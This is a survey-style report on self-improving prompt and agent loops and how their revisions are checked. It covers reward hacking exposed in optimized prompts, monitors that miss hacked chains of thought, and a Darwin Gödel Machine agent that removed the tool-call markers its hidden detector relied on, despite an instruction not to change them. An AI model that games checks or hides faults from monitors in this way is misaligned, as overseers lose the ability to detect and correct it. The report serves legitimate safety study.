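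Without the request, the results for misleading hints were nearly the same. In each of the other two environments, only one of nine runs led to hacking more than 60% of the time. The prompts from the word-game run described the hack for 32% of hacked replies, compared with 93% with the request and 1% for chains of thought.

One run is little evidence, but it is the closest to what the shop would face, because the shop is unlikely to ask its meta-agent to cheat. A loop that isn't asked for hacks may find them less often and describe them less clearly. The shop could run a second search that asks for hacks and use it only to test the judge.

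### Deleting the hack

Biddulph and Carroll next used Gemini 3 Pro as a stand-in for a human editor, to remove the hacking instructions and keep the rest. On average, this lowered the proxy score, raised true quality and reduced hacking. One prompt about delusional beliefs had separate strategies for trusting users and sceptics. Gemini deleted the one for trusting users, so the one for sceptics, a kind but firm rejection, then applied to everyone. One prompt for misleading hints had so little legitimate advice that only a single line about the answer format remained.

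The word game shows how much the editor needs to know:

| Word-game prompt | True quality (0 to 1) | Replies that hack |
|---|---|---|
| After optimization | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of the hack | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited with only a general definition of hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

The hacking rates have standard errors of 6 to 10 points, so the sizes of the changes are uncertain. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. In the word game, the editor left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it lacked the information that every user message asked for a critique.

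A human reader could make the same mistake. The contract-review prompt required every explanation to open with terms the judge rewarded, and a reader might have taken this for a house style. To recognize it as a hack, the reader would need to know what the judge rewards and what the explanations are for.

Deleting the refund line from prompt B would also lower the score that the loop optimizes. If the shop then restarted the loop, the meta-agent could add the line again, and the acceptance rule would probably approve it. The deletion will last only if the shop makes it after the final round or also changes how the score is calculated.

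### Shortening the prompt

Long prompts are harder to check because many of their instructions have no effect on the score. Biddulph and Carroll had Gemini 3 Pro divide a prompt into removable pieces and propose five combinations to delete in each of 20 rounds. They tested every shortened version and kept those with the best score for their length.

In all three environments, prompts could lose more than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the score, and the shortened prompts described the hack as often as the originals. One prompt for the fake grading script went from 742 characters to 208, and its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. The shortened version contained only the answer format and an instruction to follow the script whatever the facts.

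The shortened version is useful for inspection but could be dangerous to deploy. The method removes whatever doesn't raise the proxy score, including requirements that aren't scored. Applied to the shop's prompt, it would probably delete the rule about citing the policy. The staff should read the short version to see what raises the score, then edit the long one.

### Where the comparison may not hold

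Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that need no reasoning because they expected prompts to have the biggest advantage over chains of thought there. They expect a complex exploit in a coding task to be about as visible in a chain of thought as in a prompt.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) give some support for this in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They added irrelevant details to everyday choices, such as a remark about an airline's labour practices, and looked at cases where the detail changed a model's choice. A monitor found signs of the influence in 12% of the chains of thought when the remark was direct, and in 51% when the model had to piece the same fact together from several scattered statements. Even then, the monitor missed about half the cases, although it knew which detail to look for.

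Harder tasks don't always make the reasoning informative, either. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) reports on three models that learned from flawed scores to exceed a word limit, favour one company's answers, or write code that passed only some tests. On average, a monitor flagged only 18% of the hacked replies. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times as much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code".

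The main study also used only one task agent. Biddulph and Carroll expect other agents to behave similarly, because the tasks are easy for a model that has been told the hack, but they didn't test this.

A prompt may also omit a hack that the task agent already performs. In an early version of the word game, the agent rarely criticized its own chains regardless of the prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't have to discourage criticism. If the shop's agent already promised refunds too easily, a meta-agent could leave that habit unchanged, and nothing in the new prompt would reveal it.

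In rare cases a prompt caused hacking through indirect wording. Calling the agent a "logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. A list of recommended jargon, including "Quantum" and "RFID", led the agent to support delusions with pseudoscience. Most of these phrases remained after the editor removed the main description of the hack. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice that such phrases look odd.

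The advantage also depends on the optimizer. Language models write readable prompts, but an optimizer that searches directly over tokens may produce unreadable ones. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods which search for the prompt most likely to produce a given answer consistently yield unintelligible strings, and proposes a search that favours readable prompts.

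### A readable prompt can still surprise

A reader can understand an instruction without knowing whether the agent will follow it. Among the prompts for misleading hints, 56 caused hacking at most 20% of the time, yet 30 of those described the hack. Most of the 30 told the agent to repeat its supposed earlier answer, but the user's message told it not to, and the agent often obeyed the user. When Biddulph and Carroll tested one such prompt without the user's instruction, its average score rose from 0.69 to 0.87.

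Conversely, Han and Kim found that agents broke a format rule that was still in the prompt. The same words can also affect two models differently. *Beyond the Answer* (Pandey, Ye and Li, 2026) used a variant of GEPA on scientific reasoning and found that gains often came from rules that suited one model and failed on others. Agrawal and colleagues' prompts did transfer between two models, but a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether a rule will transfer.

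The shop should therefore read the new prompt to decide what to test. It still needs its test tickets about signed-for parcels even if the prompt doesn't mention refunds, because the habit could come from the model itself or from an instruction that seems unrelated.

### Finding faults in training environments

Developers who intend to train weights could first run the same search in the training environment, read the resulting prompt for exploits, and fix those before training begins. The word-game prompts, for instance, show that the judge should see the chain without the commentary. In these experiments reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the task agent as GEPA did, so the check would add relatively few runs.

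Faults of this kind are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one training run. One environment leaked the names of hidden tests, and another exposed the correct repair in a project's version history. Some of the fixes were for broken tasks rather than exploits.

Developers have other ways to look for exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated agent that attacks each environment before training. The agent found many exploits that the developers had not seen in earlier training, and they repeated the process until it found no more. *SimHack* (2026) uses a few reference training runs to predict when at least half of a model's attempts will involve hacking. That prediction could warn developers about hacking, but a rewritten prompt would also describe the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll didn't compare their method with an attacking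 agent, which can explore an environment directly and may be better at finding complicated exploits.

### Interpreting a trained model

Developers could also use a prompt to find out what a model has already learned. In some runs, Biddulph and Carroll showed the meta-agent scored replies from a model trained with reinforcement learning. The meta-agent then wrote instructions to help the untrained model imitate those replies. This raised the final word-game score by 0.18 on average. It had no clear effect in the other two environments, although there were too few runs with trusting users to rule out an effect there.

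The prompt may leave out part of what the trained model learned. In two of the three environments, no prompt matched the score from reinforcement learning. A prompt could also reach the same score with a different strategy from the trained model's. A commenter on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph's post about an earlier version of the study, suggested repeating the search with different random seeds to see whether the prompts are consistent, and examining the trained model's internal activity for whatever the prompt had missed.

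Yan and Hewitt tried a related method that makes the trained model's reasoning more informative. A language model compared high- and low-scoring replies from a training run and wrote eight possible descriptions of what the score rewarded. They kept the description that most improved an untrained model's score when added to the prompt. For the coding task, one description correctly identified that the score favored solutions that fail at least one valid test. They then retrained the model from the start, with the description present in half of the attempts, so that it learned to mention the real goal in its reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, but the monitor also raised more false alarms about models trained on the correct score.

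## What changes when the meta-agent can also be rewritten?

In most of the loops described so far, the meta-agent's own instructions stay fixed. Some systems let the loop rewrite those too, so a single change can improve or harm every later revision. The clearest gains so far have come from loops that started with very simple meta-agent instructions.

### Three arrangements

In a survey of this field, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, use the term "improver" for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to an agent. They warn that a system can keep producing better agents without becoming any better at improving them. Loops differ in how much of the improver can change:

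- **A fixed meta-agent** follows the same instructions in every round, as in GEPA.
- **A meta-agent with memory** also follows fixed instructions, but it keeps notes on what it has tried.
- **An editable meta-agent** has instructions or code that the loop can rewrite.

Suppose the shop's meta-agent is instructed to read the whole trace before changing any refund rule. If the loop can also edit the meta-agent, it could replace this instruction with "fix the most common complaint first". The next task prompt might score higher, but a less careful meta-agent would write every later prompt. Restoring the old instruction wouldn't repair the prompts written in the meantime. The change is also hard to evaluate because its effect appears only in the quality of later revisions.

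If the loop could also edit the judge or the acceptance rule, a change could affect how the loop evaluates later changes. The systems below all keep some part of this process fixed.

### Promptbreeder

An early version of the idea involved only prompt text. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, bred a population of 50 units. Each unit usually held two task prompts and a mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task prompts, such as "Make a variant of the prompt." The system repeatedly compared two units on random training questions and replaced the loser with an altered copy of the winner. The main alterations were:

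new task prompt = LLM(mutation prompt + old task prompt)

new mutation prompt = LLM(fixed prompt + old mutation prompt)

The fixed prompt was "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". A mutation prompt survived if the task prompts in its unit did well, and the system never scored it separately.

With PaLM 2-L, the evolved prompts solved 83.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 80.2% for the "Take a deep breath" instruction. They scored 89% on a hate-speech benchmark, where a simple handwritten prompt scored 80%.

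Rewriting the mutation prompts seems to have contributed little of this. In one test on the hate-speech benchmark, Fernando and colleagues gave the system only the vague task description "Solve the Problem". The full system scored 81.6%, and a version with fixed mutation prompts and no variety in its starting prompts scored 68.7%. Restoring the rewriting of mutation prompts added 1.7 points, varying the starting mutation prompts added 3.3 more, and varying the starting task prompts added the last 7.9. Restoring these features in a different order might change their shares, but varied starting prompts appear to have mattered most.

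### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with benchmark tests. Its coding agent reads the logs of its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The task agent and the meta-agent are therefore the same program, and the loop changes the whole harness. The model's weights stay fixed, as does the software that runs the tests, stores the agents in an archive and picks which one to modify next.

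The table gives scores after 80 rounds on the tasks used in the search. Polyglot is a set of coding exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed meta-agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive (always modifies the latest working agent) | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. On SWE-bench, the full system gained 30 points and a version with a fixed meta-agent gained 19, so self-rewriting accounts for the smaller part of the gain. The archive seems to have mattered more than self-rewriting. These comparisons are uncertain because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot.

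Some direct evidence also suggests that the agent got better at rewriting itself. On SWE-bench, 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the meta-agent was fixed. But nearly half of the self-modifications broke this basic ability, and the fixed software discarded those agents.

### The agent that removed the markers

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to repair a known fault. In very long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote imaginary tool calls as plain text, along with imaginary results in which all tests had passed. The agent's code recorded each real tool call with special markers, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Scores were averaged over three tasks, and an agent could earn the maximum of 2 by avoiding imitations and using real tools throughout.

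One agent scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had removed the markers from its code despite an instruction not to change them. This stopped the detector from finding the fault but did not fix it.

The detector stayed fixed and hidden from the agent, but the agent could edit the code that produced the detector's input. Comments in the new code describe the change as a move to a structured format, so the agent may have meant it as ordinary tidying. The loop would have rewarded the change either way. This kind of hacking was more common when agents could read the detector's code.

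Something similar could happen with prompt text alone. Suppose the shop's program finds refund promises by searching replies for the word "refund". If a prompt told the agent to offer "store credit or money back", the unchanged program would miss those promises.

### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that its benchmark tests the same skill that self-modification requires. This is plausible for coding, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers won't necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore puts a task agent and a separate meta-agent in one program and lets the meta-agent edit both. In the main experiments, the evaluation and the rule for choosing which agent to modify stay fixed.

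One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. Another was to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. These are median scores on held-out tasks from five runs of 100 rounds:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed meta-agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
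| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The gain on paper review looks bigger than it is because the starting agent scored zero for not answering in the required format. The accuracy figures in one run's notes imply that about half the papers had been accepted, so random guesses in the right format would probably have scored about 0.5.

The fixed meta-agent usually failed to fix even the format, but this reflects its instructions more than fixed meta-agents in general. Those instructions gave it the location of the code and past results and the number of rounds left, and let it change anything. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had fixed instructions suited to each task, and hyperagents did not beat it by a statistically significant margin.

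Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta-agent itself had improved. They moved meta-agents from the earlier runs to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems, and stopped them from changing further. Each meta-agent then had 50 rounds to improve a task agent:

improvement = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

The median improvement was 0.620 with the rewritten meta-agents and zero with the original meta-agent. Transferring only the earlier task agents gave 0.100. These results are good evidence that a loop can improve a meta-agent in ways that carry over to a different task, although the starting agent again scored zero because of its output format.

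The advantage nearly disappeared in a longer experiment where the meta-agents could keep rewriting themselves. After 200 rounds, the loops that began with transferred agents scored 0.640 and those that began from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Transfer seems to have saved time more than it raised the final score. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

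The meta-agents' additions to themselves included a performance tracker and a file of lasting notes, which are the kind of memory that people build into other loops. One note recorded that a revision had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers and that accuracy had fallen to 52%, from 61% two versions earlier. The meta-agent then wrote a stricter prompt.

### META-TTL

*Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a meta-agent that can be edited only through its prompt text. A task agent attempts the same task several times, and the meta-agent rewrites the task agent's prompt after each attempt. During training, an outer loop reads a whole series of attempts, proposes new instructions for the meta-agent, and adopts them if they do better on validation tasks. The instructions then stay fixed during testing. The model weights and the outer loop's procedure never change.

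The score gives more weight to later attempts. If J_k is the result of attempt k and J_max is the best possible result, then

score = Σ k J_k / Σ k J_max

An agent that gets 20, 40 and 60 out of 100 on three attempts scores (20 + 80 + 180) / 600, or 0.47. The same results in reverse order score 0.33. The outer loop therefore favours instructions that help the task agent improve over several revisions.

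On a set of text adventure games, the average scores over five runs were:

| Method | Three training games | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.195 | 0.228 |
| Meta-agent with untrained instructions | 0.215 | 0.286 |
| EvoTest, which changes the agent's whole configuration | 0.323 | 0.325 |
| META-TTL | 0.396 | 0.414 |

The two meta-agent rows use the same models and structure, so the difference between them comes from the instructions. On *Zork 3*, one of the new games, rewriting with the untrained instructions scored 0.248, which was worse than the 0.356 scored without rewriting. Rewriting with the trained instructions scored 0.427.

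Three new games are a small sample, but Lou and colleagues also found gains in web navigation and simulated customer service, including for a telecom service left out of training. The scores measure only task success, so they don't show whether the rewritten prompts kept requirements that weren't scored.

### Replacing the judge

A loop that could freely rewrite its judge might simply make the judge more lenient. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, allow the judge to change only at set checkpoints. The loop can edit the code of the task agents, the judges and the meta-agent, while the software that runs the search and keeps the scores stays fixed. The procedure is:

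1. Between checkpoints, one frozen judge grades all the task agents that need a judge.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops other judges and tests them on a fixed set of cases with human or objective labels, called the anchor.
3. At a checkpoint, a new judge takes over only if it has a higher anchor score than the current one. The score is a cautious estimate that allows for luck. With the 5th percentile as the estimate, a judge that is right on 9 of 10 cases gets about 64%, and one that is right on 90 of 100 gets about 84%.
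4. The system erases all results that depended on the old judge, so that it never compares marks from different judges.

If every judge's measured score is within η of its exact score on the anchor, a new judge can be at most 2η worse than the old one. This bound accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the anchor. If the shop's staff had overlooked delivery receipts when labelling the anchor tickets, a judge that also overlooked them would still score well.

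On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, the evolved agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search without an evolving judge. All the scores reported for evolved agents on this benchmark are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that there were only 28 held-out tasks and that the two agents differed by two tasks. On Polyglot the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, and the system with the evolving judge used fewer tokens in its search.

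Scientific papers have no objective score. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from agents trained with evolving judges, and 21.8% from the baseline. Iacob and colleagues also found that reviewers could be too lenient towards AI-written papers. They then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, which produced a reviewer equally strict with human and AI work. This reward is reasonable if most of those papers were poor, but it could also teach a reviewer to reject good ones.

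*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) keeps the top layer of the process fixed instead. One model runs a harness, rewrites it, and rewrites the strategy for rewriting it, but the code that controls this last step cannot change. Scores rose by 15 to 39 points over the initial harness in four text-based game environments, though this comparison doesn't show how much rewriting the strategy contributed. In a fifth environment, NetHack, the model was too weak for any harness to help.

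### Is a memory enough?

The rewritten hyperagents had built themselves a memory. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu's thesis, tested whether adding one directly would bring much of the benefit, using two loops based on ACE. In both, the meta-agent had a lasting memory separate from the lessons that the task agent reads. One loop prepared this memory in advance by retrying tasks. On AppWorld, neither loop reliably beat the corresponding version without the extra memory. With a smaller model, the loop with memory wrote a much longer list of lessons and did worse.

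The earlier study *The Optimizer Is the Agent* found instead that its meta-agent did better with a memory, possibly because it could test several prompts on the same tasks and record which edits had failed, whereas Hu's agents attempted each task only once. AppWorld's tasks also have a lot in common, so the task agent's own lessons may already have contained most of the useful experience.

Hu's result makes it less likely that note-taking alone explains the hyperagents' gains. It isn't direct evidence against editable meta-agents, because Hu tested a memory rather than rewritten instructions.

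### When self-modification can prevent learning

A learner that keeps expanding what it can do may lose the ability to tell a good rule from one that fit its examples by chance. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, work out when this happens. They use a standard definition of learning, which requires that a learner given enough examples can reliably find a rule close to the best one available, whatever the source of the examples.

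The answer depends on the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of yes-or-no rules is. It is the largest number of cases for which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "refund orders below a certain amount" can accept or refuse any single order, but none can refund a £30 order and refuse a £20 one, so the family's VC dimension is 1. A very flexible family can match any set of answers, even random ones, so a perfect match is no evidence that a rule will work on new cases.

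Let G be all the rules that the learner might reach by modifying itself. The theorem is that learning remains possible exactly when there is a finite limit K such that

VC(G) ≤ K

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a learner that separates two kinds of points on a line using a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can match any labels on d + 1 points, so degree nine fits ten examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the existing examples and often improves it, so nothing stops a learner guided only by this fit from raising the degree further. If the degree can grow without limit, no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee learning.

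The proof that a learner will end up in this situation assumes that the learner gets a bonus for becoming more flexible. Ordinary prompt loops have no such bonus, so for them the theory shows only that repeated improvements can lead to this situation.

Under the proposed remedy, a new version must belong to a family of limited flexibility, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data. It must also reduce the validation error by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest measurement error for any version in that family and τ is an extra margin. Each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, with high probability. If an agent starts with a 40% error rate, the best version in the family has 10%, and τ is two percentage points, the loop can accept at most 15 changes. It can reuse the same validation tasks in every round because ε bounds the measurement error for every version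 in the family.

The guarantee fails if the learner can weaken these tests. Wang and colleagues say that the tests must either stay fixed or change only in ways that preserve the limit, but they don't claim to have fully solved how to protect the tests. The missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine show that the test's inputs need protection too.

### How far the theorem applies to prompts

Prompt length is limited because a model can read only so many tokens. Suppose the shop limits prompts to 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are then about N = 100,000^1,000 possible prompts. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same input, the VC dimension is at most log₂ N, or about 16,600, so the theorem's condition holds. Rewriting the meta-agent changes which of these prompts the loop finds, but it can't add new ones.

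The limit is far too high to be useful in practice, though. A standard bound on the measurement error for all N prompts at once, with n validation tickets and an error probability of δ, is

ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

The shop would need about 2.3 million tickets to bring ε down to five points with 95% confidence. Even then, a new prompt would have to improve the score by more than ten points. The earlier bounds, which count only the prompts a loop has tried or favour natural wording, are more practical for prompt text.

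The theorem is more relevant to harnesses, where a meta-agent can keep adding code, tools and stored memories. Limiting each part separately may not be enough, because the parts together can be more flexible than any one of them alone.

The theory also assumes that tasks keep coming from the same source, but the shop's customers will ask about new products and policies. The guarantee covers only the error that validation measures, so it doesn't protect against a flawed judge.

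## Which safeguards catch bad revisions, and what do they cost?

Some loops have almost no safeguards. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, the loop replaces the old harness with any new one that runs, without comparing their scores. PROCTOR, the design in Wahi's field report on contract review and code quality, has several layers of safeguards. Judging by its records, automatic checks of a revision's text use almost no resources but find only the faults someone thought to list. Retesting uses far more resources and finds revisions that lower the score, but neither method helps when a bad revision raises it.

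### One revision's path through PROCTOR

PROCTOR divides the meta-agent's work among four roles:

- **The Critic** reads failed cases and writes a diagnosis, but may not propose new wording.
- **The Optimizer** turns the diagnosis into a patch, a short list of edits to the task prompt.
- **The Teacher** reads the patch and grades it. It considers whether the new rules apply beyond the failed cases, whether they are concise, and whether the task agent could follow them.
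- **The Orchestrator** runs the tests and applies approved patches. Only this role has tools and access to files.

The separation keeps a model from approving its own work or looking up the answers. It doesn't protect against a fault in the Orchestrator, which both runs the checks and applies the patches.

Fixed mechanical checks run on each patch before the Teacher reviews it. They reject a patch that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits (five if the Critic has called for restructuring), or tells the task agent to read files, search, run commands or call other services. They also reject a patch that makes the prompt unreadable to the software or changes the required output format. The Teacher can't overrule these rejections.

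Let S be the current prompt, p the patch and S ⊕ p the patched prompt. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, and T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it. R is the pass rate on the search tasks. PROCTOR applies the patch only if both verdicts are 1,

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1

and keeps it only if the pass rate doesn't fall:

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S)

Suppose the shop's patch turns prompt A into prompt B by adding the rules on yes-or-no answers and refunds for missing parcels. The patch has two edits and no examples, and it doesn't change the output format, so M(p) = 1. Both rules are short, general and easy to follow, so the Teacher would probably approve them. Prompt B resolves four of the five validation tickets from the GEPA example, up from two with prompt A. PROCTOR keeps the whole patch, including the refund rule that costs the shop money.

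The mechanical checks could also reject a rule the shop needs, such as "Look up the order before promising a refund," because they ban instructions to use tools. That ban makes sense for Wahi's test agents, which run without tools, but the shop would need a different check.

A rejected patch goes back to the Optimizer with the reasons, for up to three attempts. If all three fail, PROCTOR restores the last good prompt. Wahi acknowledges that the Optimizer may learn what this Teacher accepts instead of writing a better patch. Retries weaken the review even without such learning. If the Teacher wrongly approves one bad patch in five, and its verdicts are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of three bad patches is 49%.

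### What the checks caught

Over about fifty rounds on ten sets of test cases, the automatic checks recorded 13 rejections or reversions:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the patch | 6 |
| Patch told the task agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Patch added too many examples | 2 |
| Placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

This total probably overstates what the finished design prevented. The last two rows, the gutted rubric and the agents that copied stored answers, appear to be early incidents that led to that design. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples and the mechanical check allowed one. Excluding these rows and rejections leaves nine events.

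Six of the nine were patches that lowered the pass rate after the Teacher had approved them. The worst cut it from 88.9% to 33.3%, probably from eight of nine cases to three. Some of the smaller drops could be chance, since most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. The table omits the Teacher's own rejections, so it doesn't show how many bad patches the Teacher stopped, but it does show that reading a patch is a poor substitute for running it.

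In one round on 100 contract cases, running the test cases took about 45 million tokens, 3,000 times the roughly 15,000 used to diagnose, draft and grade the patch. No safeguard rejected anything in that run. A second Teacher would add almost nothing to the total token use, but doubling the number of test cases would nearly double it.

### Held-out and impossible cases

PROCTOR divides its cases into search and held-out sets once, before the first round. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher have no access to the held-out cases, and the Orchestrator receives only the overall pass rate on them. If the search pass rate rises in a round and the held-out rate doesn't, PROCTOR records a warning, but the acceptance rule doesn't use it.

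In the run on 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 search cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim that the gains generalize, but 10.5 points is two cases out of 19. Seven of the ten test sets had fewer than 20 cases, too few for PROCTOR to hold any back.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* found that scoring the first and current instructions on 64 items never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about six points. If Wahi's 45 million tokens covered one pass through 100 cases, scoring two prompts on 64 new cases would take about 58 million tokens.

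Stricter acceptance rules may not make up for a small test set. In the same study, none of the stricter rules tested did better over whole runs than keeping any instruction that scored higher than the current one. This may be because an instruction that gets a lucky score on a reused test set is hard to replace, which already makes the simple rule strict.

PROCTOR also includes cases that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a faulty contract case that required agents to flag an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that copied stored answers passed it, which exposed them. Wahi now recommends planting one such case in each set and starting an audit after any perfect score. The shop could write a ticket whose expected reply contains a random code found only in the answer file.

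An impossible case can reveal that an agent is using leaked answers, however it got them, unless the agent fails the case on purpose. It can't detect unwarranted refunds or the use of words that the judge scores highly, because neither requires the answer file. The shop should also keep the case out of the search tasks, because a meta-agent that saw it fail in every round might write a rule to fix it.

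### Can the judge be repaired?

A better judge would improve every test that depends on it. Wahi tried to improve the code-quality judge over six rounds, measuring how often its score exactly matched the reference score for 54 codebases:

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
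| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar fault in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the rubric did not improve agreement. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording but had the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement by 9.3 points. Wahi's explanation is that when a model gives the score first, it then writes reasons to justify that score.

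The gain is five codebases over round 5, the worst round, but only three over the original rubric. The mean error also fell, so the change probably helped, but a model had supplied most of the reference scores. Tuning on a small set also exaggerated the judge's accuracy. The prompt that scored 80% on the 15 codebases used for calibration reached only 51.9% on all 54.

Other work has had more success with rewriting a judge. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) alternates between rewriting the task agent's instructions and the judge's, and reports that both agents improved on all four benchmarks. The judge examines files and full traces, and it can start from minimal instructions, which leaves a lot of room for improvement. The rewriting uses no correct answers, but by default DUET uses a separate labelled set to choose which versions to keep.

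A stricter judge can also reject more good work. In *Penumbra* (2026), a loop expanded the checklists of a judge that looks for breaches of regulatory obligations. The share of breaches the judge caught rose by 3.4 percentage points, but the share of compliant outputs it wrongly flagged rose from 2.6% to 18.2%. A meta-agent relying on that judge would try to fix all of these false failures.

In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) attack each grading rubric before using it. A model that has read the rubric writes a deliberately useless answer designed to score well. The same model also answers the task honestly, with the rubric hidden. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the system tries to repair the rubric. The repairs it adopted cut the useless answer's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01. But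 after the first repair during training, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

### A fixed baseline for leniency

Dai and colleagues' system also rewrites a short memo that guides its rubrics. The memo could make honest answers beat useless ones simply by making the rubrics easier, so the system gives each version a penalty score, where lower is better:

g = L + 2 × max(0, H − H₀ − 0.02)

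L is how much higher the useless answers score than the honest ones, on average, and H is the average score of the honest answers. H₀ is the value of H under the first memo the system measured, and it never changes.

Suppose honest answers average 0.50 at first, and each new memo raises the average by 0.015. If each version were compared only with the previous one, the increase would never exceed the allowance of 0.02. After ten changes, however, the average is 0.65, which is 0.15 above the fixed baseline, so the penalty is 2 × (0.15 − 0.02) = 0.26. The system also restores the earlier memo if a new one scores more than 0.02 below the best so far.

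The comparison works because a model with fixed weights writes the honest answers. If their scores rise, the likely cause is easier grading or easier tasks. The shop could do the same by keeping 200 old replies and regrading them with each new version of its judge. This would show if the judge became more lenient, but it would not detect a fault the first version already had.

The complete system, using a 9-billion-parameter model, scored 10.9 points higher than ordinary self-training on a benchmark of clinical tasks. The system also trained the model's weights, and the result doesn't show how much the fixed baseline contributed to the gain.

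### Limits on what a revision may change

In Mao, Qu and colleagues' *SafeEvolve* (2026), a loop uses traces of attacks to revise either a safety prompt or a collection of safety skills. Each revision changes one component. The old and new versions run on the same tasks, and the new one must gain at least a set margin without doing worse on safety, ordinary tasks or the quality of execution. These are the results of changing only the safety prompt, with the model's weights fixed:

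| Measure | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 2.4% → 1.3% | 13.4% → 5.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 59.8% → 60.8% | 44.3% → 52.6% |
| Successful attacks, AgentDyn | 6.9% → 6.2% | 19.6% → 7.7% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDyn | 15.0% → 20.0% | 20.0% → 11.7% |
| Harmful requests refused, AgentHarm | 29.0% → 48.9% | 7.4% → 34.7% |

AgentDojo and AgentDyn hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as emails and web pages. In AgentHarm, the user makes the harmful request. The new prompts improved safety on every measure in the table, and the loop found useful revisions, whereas Han and Kim's selection gate had often rejected every revision. But with the new prompts, the second model completed far fewer ordinary tasks on AgentDyn, apparently seven out of 60 instead of 12. The acceptance rule forbids such losses,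 but it is checked only on the loop's own tasks.

The evolved skills made the first model refuse 77.0% of harmful requests, but they also lowered its score on harmless AgentHarm requests from 83.1 to 77.5. The evolved prompt left that score almost unchanged.

*Enmo Safety* (2026) restricts the edits themselves. Each update makes one of seven kinds of change, which include adding a clause to the safety prompt but not removing one. A similar restriction would have stopped Wahi's meta-agent from deleting the tax rules. New text can't exceed 500 characters or include phrases like "always comply", and the whole safety prompt must stay under 6,000 characters. But a new clause could still contradict an old one, and a list of banned phrases may miss the same idea in different words.

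### A supervisor that writes into the prompt

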